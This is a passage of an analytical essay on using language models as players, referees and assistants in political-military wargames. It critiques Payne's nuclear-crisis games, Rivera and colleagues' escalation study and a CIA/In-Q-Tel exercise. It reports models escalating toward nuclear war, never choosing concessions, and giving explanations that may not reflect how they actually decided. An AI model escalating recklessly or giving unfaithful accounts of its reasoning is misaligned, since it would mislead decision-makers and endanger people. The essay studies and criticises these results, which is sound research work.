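In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reduced this problem by having different models play one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

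Every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next action, announces what it intends to do, and then chooses what it will actually do. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program gives each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only written descriptions.

Nine games had no stated deadline, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. The models' records against one another differed greatly between the two groups.

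| | No stated deadline | Stated deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and extremely aggressive in those with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may become dangerous under it. But no scenario appeared both with and without a deadline. The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Those with one included a scenario in which the side that struck first would probably survive, and another in which defeat meant the end of the government and the briefing said that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these threats rather than to the deadline.

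Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the design cannot fully separate the two explanations, but argues that the consistency of each model's behaviour across scenarios points to time pressure. The number of games is also small. If deadlines had no effect and the games were independent, splits as uneven as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still occur about 6 per cent of the time. A clearer test would run one scenario many times with a deadline and many times without, keeping the rest of the briefing identical.

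Random accidents make the outcomes harder to interpret. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. A model that takes ten such actions at a 10 per cent risk has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, and accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

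GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two of its 14 games, both times because of an accident. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a series of tactical strikes. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war in some footnotes, but explains in the main text that only Gemini did so deliberately, once. Like dice in a human game, these accidents make a game's ending a poor guide to what the player decided.

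The scoring rule may matter even more. After each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Threats to destroy cities count for much less until one side has used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see these rules as numbers, but they could see how territory changed after each turn, so any player who wanted to win might learn to escalate.

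In the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, a result Payne calls "somewhat alarming". It would be more alarming if a concession could earn something in return. Payne could test whether models would then make concessions by changing the rules so that, for example, a small withdrawal sometimes ends the crisis on acceptable terms.

### What becomes cheap and what stays uncertain

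Human players and referees could not practically have produced this many games. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, eight nations could each take three actions a day for 14 days, for a total of up to 336 actions per run. A human referee who spent three minutes on each action would need almost 17 hours for one run and about 2,500 hours for all 150.

Language models do not entirely remove the limits on a game's size. Rivera and colleagues settled on eight nations and 14 turns partly because more would have cost too much, and they used a cheaper model to describe the consequences for the same reason. Studying the results also takes time. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which would take 52 hours to read at 250 words a minute. With 2,000 games of that length, an analyst would have to use another program to summarize them or read only a small sample.

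A large number of runs can also create a false sense of certainty. If Hogan and Brennen had run the game with two hawks 2,000 times and found armed conflict in 1,400 of them, the plausible range would have shrunk from 46–88 per cent to 68–72 per cent. The extra runs would have measured more precisely how often one model, with one set of instructions, writes a story that contains a war, but they would not have improved estimates of how often two real governments would fight.

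Runs vary because a language model picks each word partly at random. Users can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, which Rivera and colleagues set at 1.0 for four of their models and 0.5 for Llama 2. Raising it can produce more varied endings even though nothing in the scenario has changed. No setting reproduces the variation between human groups, which comes from differences in people's knowledge, interests and tempers.

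Using several models gives some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of model. In Payne's scenario about an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. A researcher who had used only the first pairing would have thought the situation much less dangerous than one who had used only the second.

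Models from different companies may share biases, because their makers train them on much of the same text. Adding more models would not correct a bias that all of them have. Rivera and colleagues suggest that international relations researchers have studied how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, and that models may have picked up this bias. The team had not tested this idea.

Comparing models with people is the best check available. Lamparth and colleagues could identify the models' unusual preferences only because 48 human teams had played the same game. The designer of a game about an AI race could run it 20 times with people, see which of the players' choices a model reproduces, and use the model only for questions that depend on those choices. Even then, the model might not behave like people if the designer changed the scenario.

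Model runs can be useful without this check if the designer uses them to look for problems. Twenty runs overnight might show that one team always wins or that a rule rewards endless escalation. They might also produce a move the designer had not considered. People can judge whether the move makes sense, so it doesn't matter how often the model would choose it.

### People playing alongside models

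Models can also assist human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel held in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to an international crisis, each with an AI assistant. They could choose among six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor, a tactician who focused on immediate problems and a strategist who took a longer view.

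An earlier trial had gone less well. It used Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and players tried to look up current events as if it were a search engine. Some became frustrated, which affected their opinion of the whole game. For the April game, the organizers switched to the larger GPT-4o and wrote a guide with sample questions. In the trial, they had also tried to give each player a personalized assistant, but the assistants all behaved much alike. The organizers concluded that people could not know what they wanted before seeing what was possible, so they offered the six ready-made personas instead.

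In the April game, players used their assistants to understand the scenario, find facts, compare courses of action and write up recommendations. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested something they had not considered, and the same share said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one of the six players had asked an assistant for its sources, and that player had much more experience with AI than the others.

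Some of the assistant's answers exceeded 1,000 words, and players seemed to dislike long answers even when the content was useful. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 words takes four minutes, a fifth of a 20-minute discussion. An assistant can therefore use up the time that the designer hoped to save and leave players less time to negotiate.

The choice of model also influenced the advice. Mistral 7B often recommended diplomacy even when its persona called for something else, and the larger GPT-3.5 did so less often. If a designer wanted to know whether officials would negotiate, an assistant with this tendency would push them towards negotiating. The designer could give assistants to only half of the groups and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

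### Cheaper games and hidden workings

CSIS, a policy research institute in Washington, argues in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that language models could open wargaming to many more people. It puts the cost of a typical American government wargame at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The most suitable players are often too busy to attend, and people with connections to the Chinese or Russian government are even harder to recruit. Models could play these roles, so that a student or a small charity could run a game that now requires a government budget.

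CSIS also hopes for better research. A designer with money for one big game tends to build it around the most frightening scenario, and the results depend on that choice. If games were cheap, the designer could run the same decision from several starting points and see which conclusions hold each time. CSIS wants designers to record their prompts and label their data so that others can repeat the work. One of the CSIS paper's three authors works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the American government and stands to gain from their wider use, but this doesn't weaken the argument about starting points.

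The proposal to have models stand in for Chinese officials is weaker. Players of Intelligence Rising often knew too little about China, and a model may well supply more facts. But nobody can tell whether the terms it accepts in a game are terms Beijing would accept, and its fluent answers may make this uncertainty easier to forget than a human player's hesitant ones would.

Rivera and colleagues cite research by Emery on Cold War games at RAND, which found that heavily computerized games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery's explanation is that people in a realistic game feel the weight of their decisions, and a computer model does not. Those programs worked nothing like language models, so the finding is a reason to test current models but doesn't prove that they have the same fault.

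A more basic objection is that players cannot learn from a result if they cannot find out why it happened. A model can explain its rulings, as a human facilitator can, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached them. This would be a particular problem in the AI Futures Project's planned online exercise, which would have no facilitator to ask.

Payne tried to reduce the problem by making each model write an assessment and a forecast before it chose an action, then giving it both texts when it made the final decision. Some evidence suggests that the reasoning mattered. Claude, for example, described a limit on how far it would escalate and kept to it. But in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and then did little about it. Payne notes that researchers have the same difficulty with people, whose stated reasons may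 also not be their real ones. Human players, though, can at least be questioned by others who know them and watched them play.

A language model acting as referee can also give the odds before someone rolls a die, as a human facilitator can. But giving the odds does not show what they are based on, or prevent the false precision that critics of computer adjudication warn about.

Recording the prompts, as CSIS recommends, lets other researchers repeat a game only as long as they can still use the same model. Companies often withdraw old models, and a replacement may play differently. Designers can avoid this by using a model that runs on their own computer, such as Mistral 7B, and keeping a copy. But Brennan and colleagues found that larger models often followed their personas more faithfully, so designers may have to choose between a game that others can repeat exactly and one with more convincing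 players.
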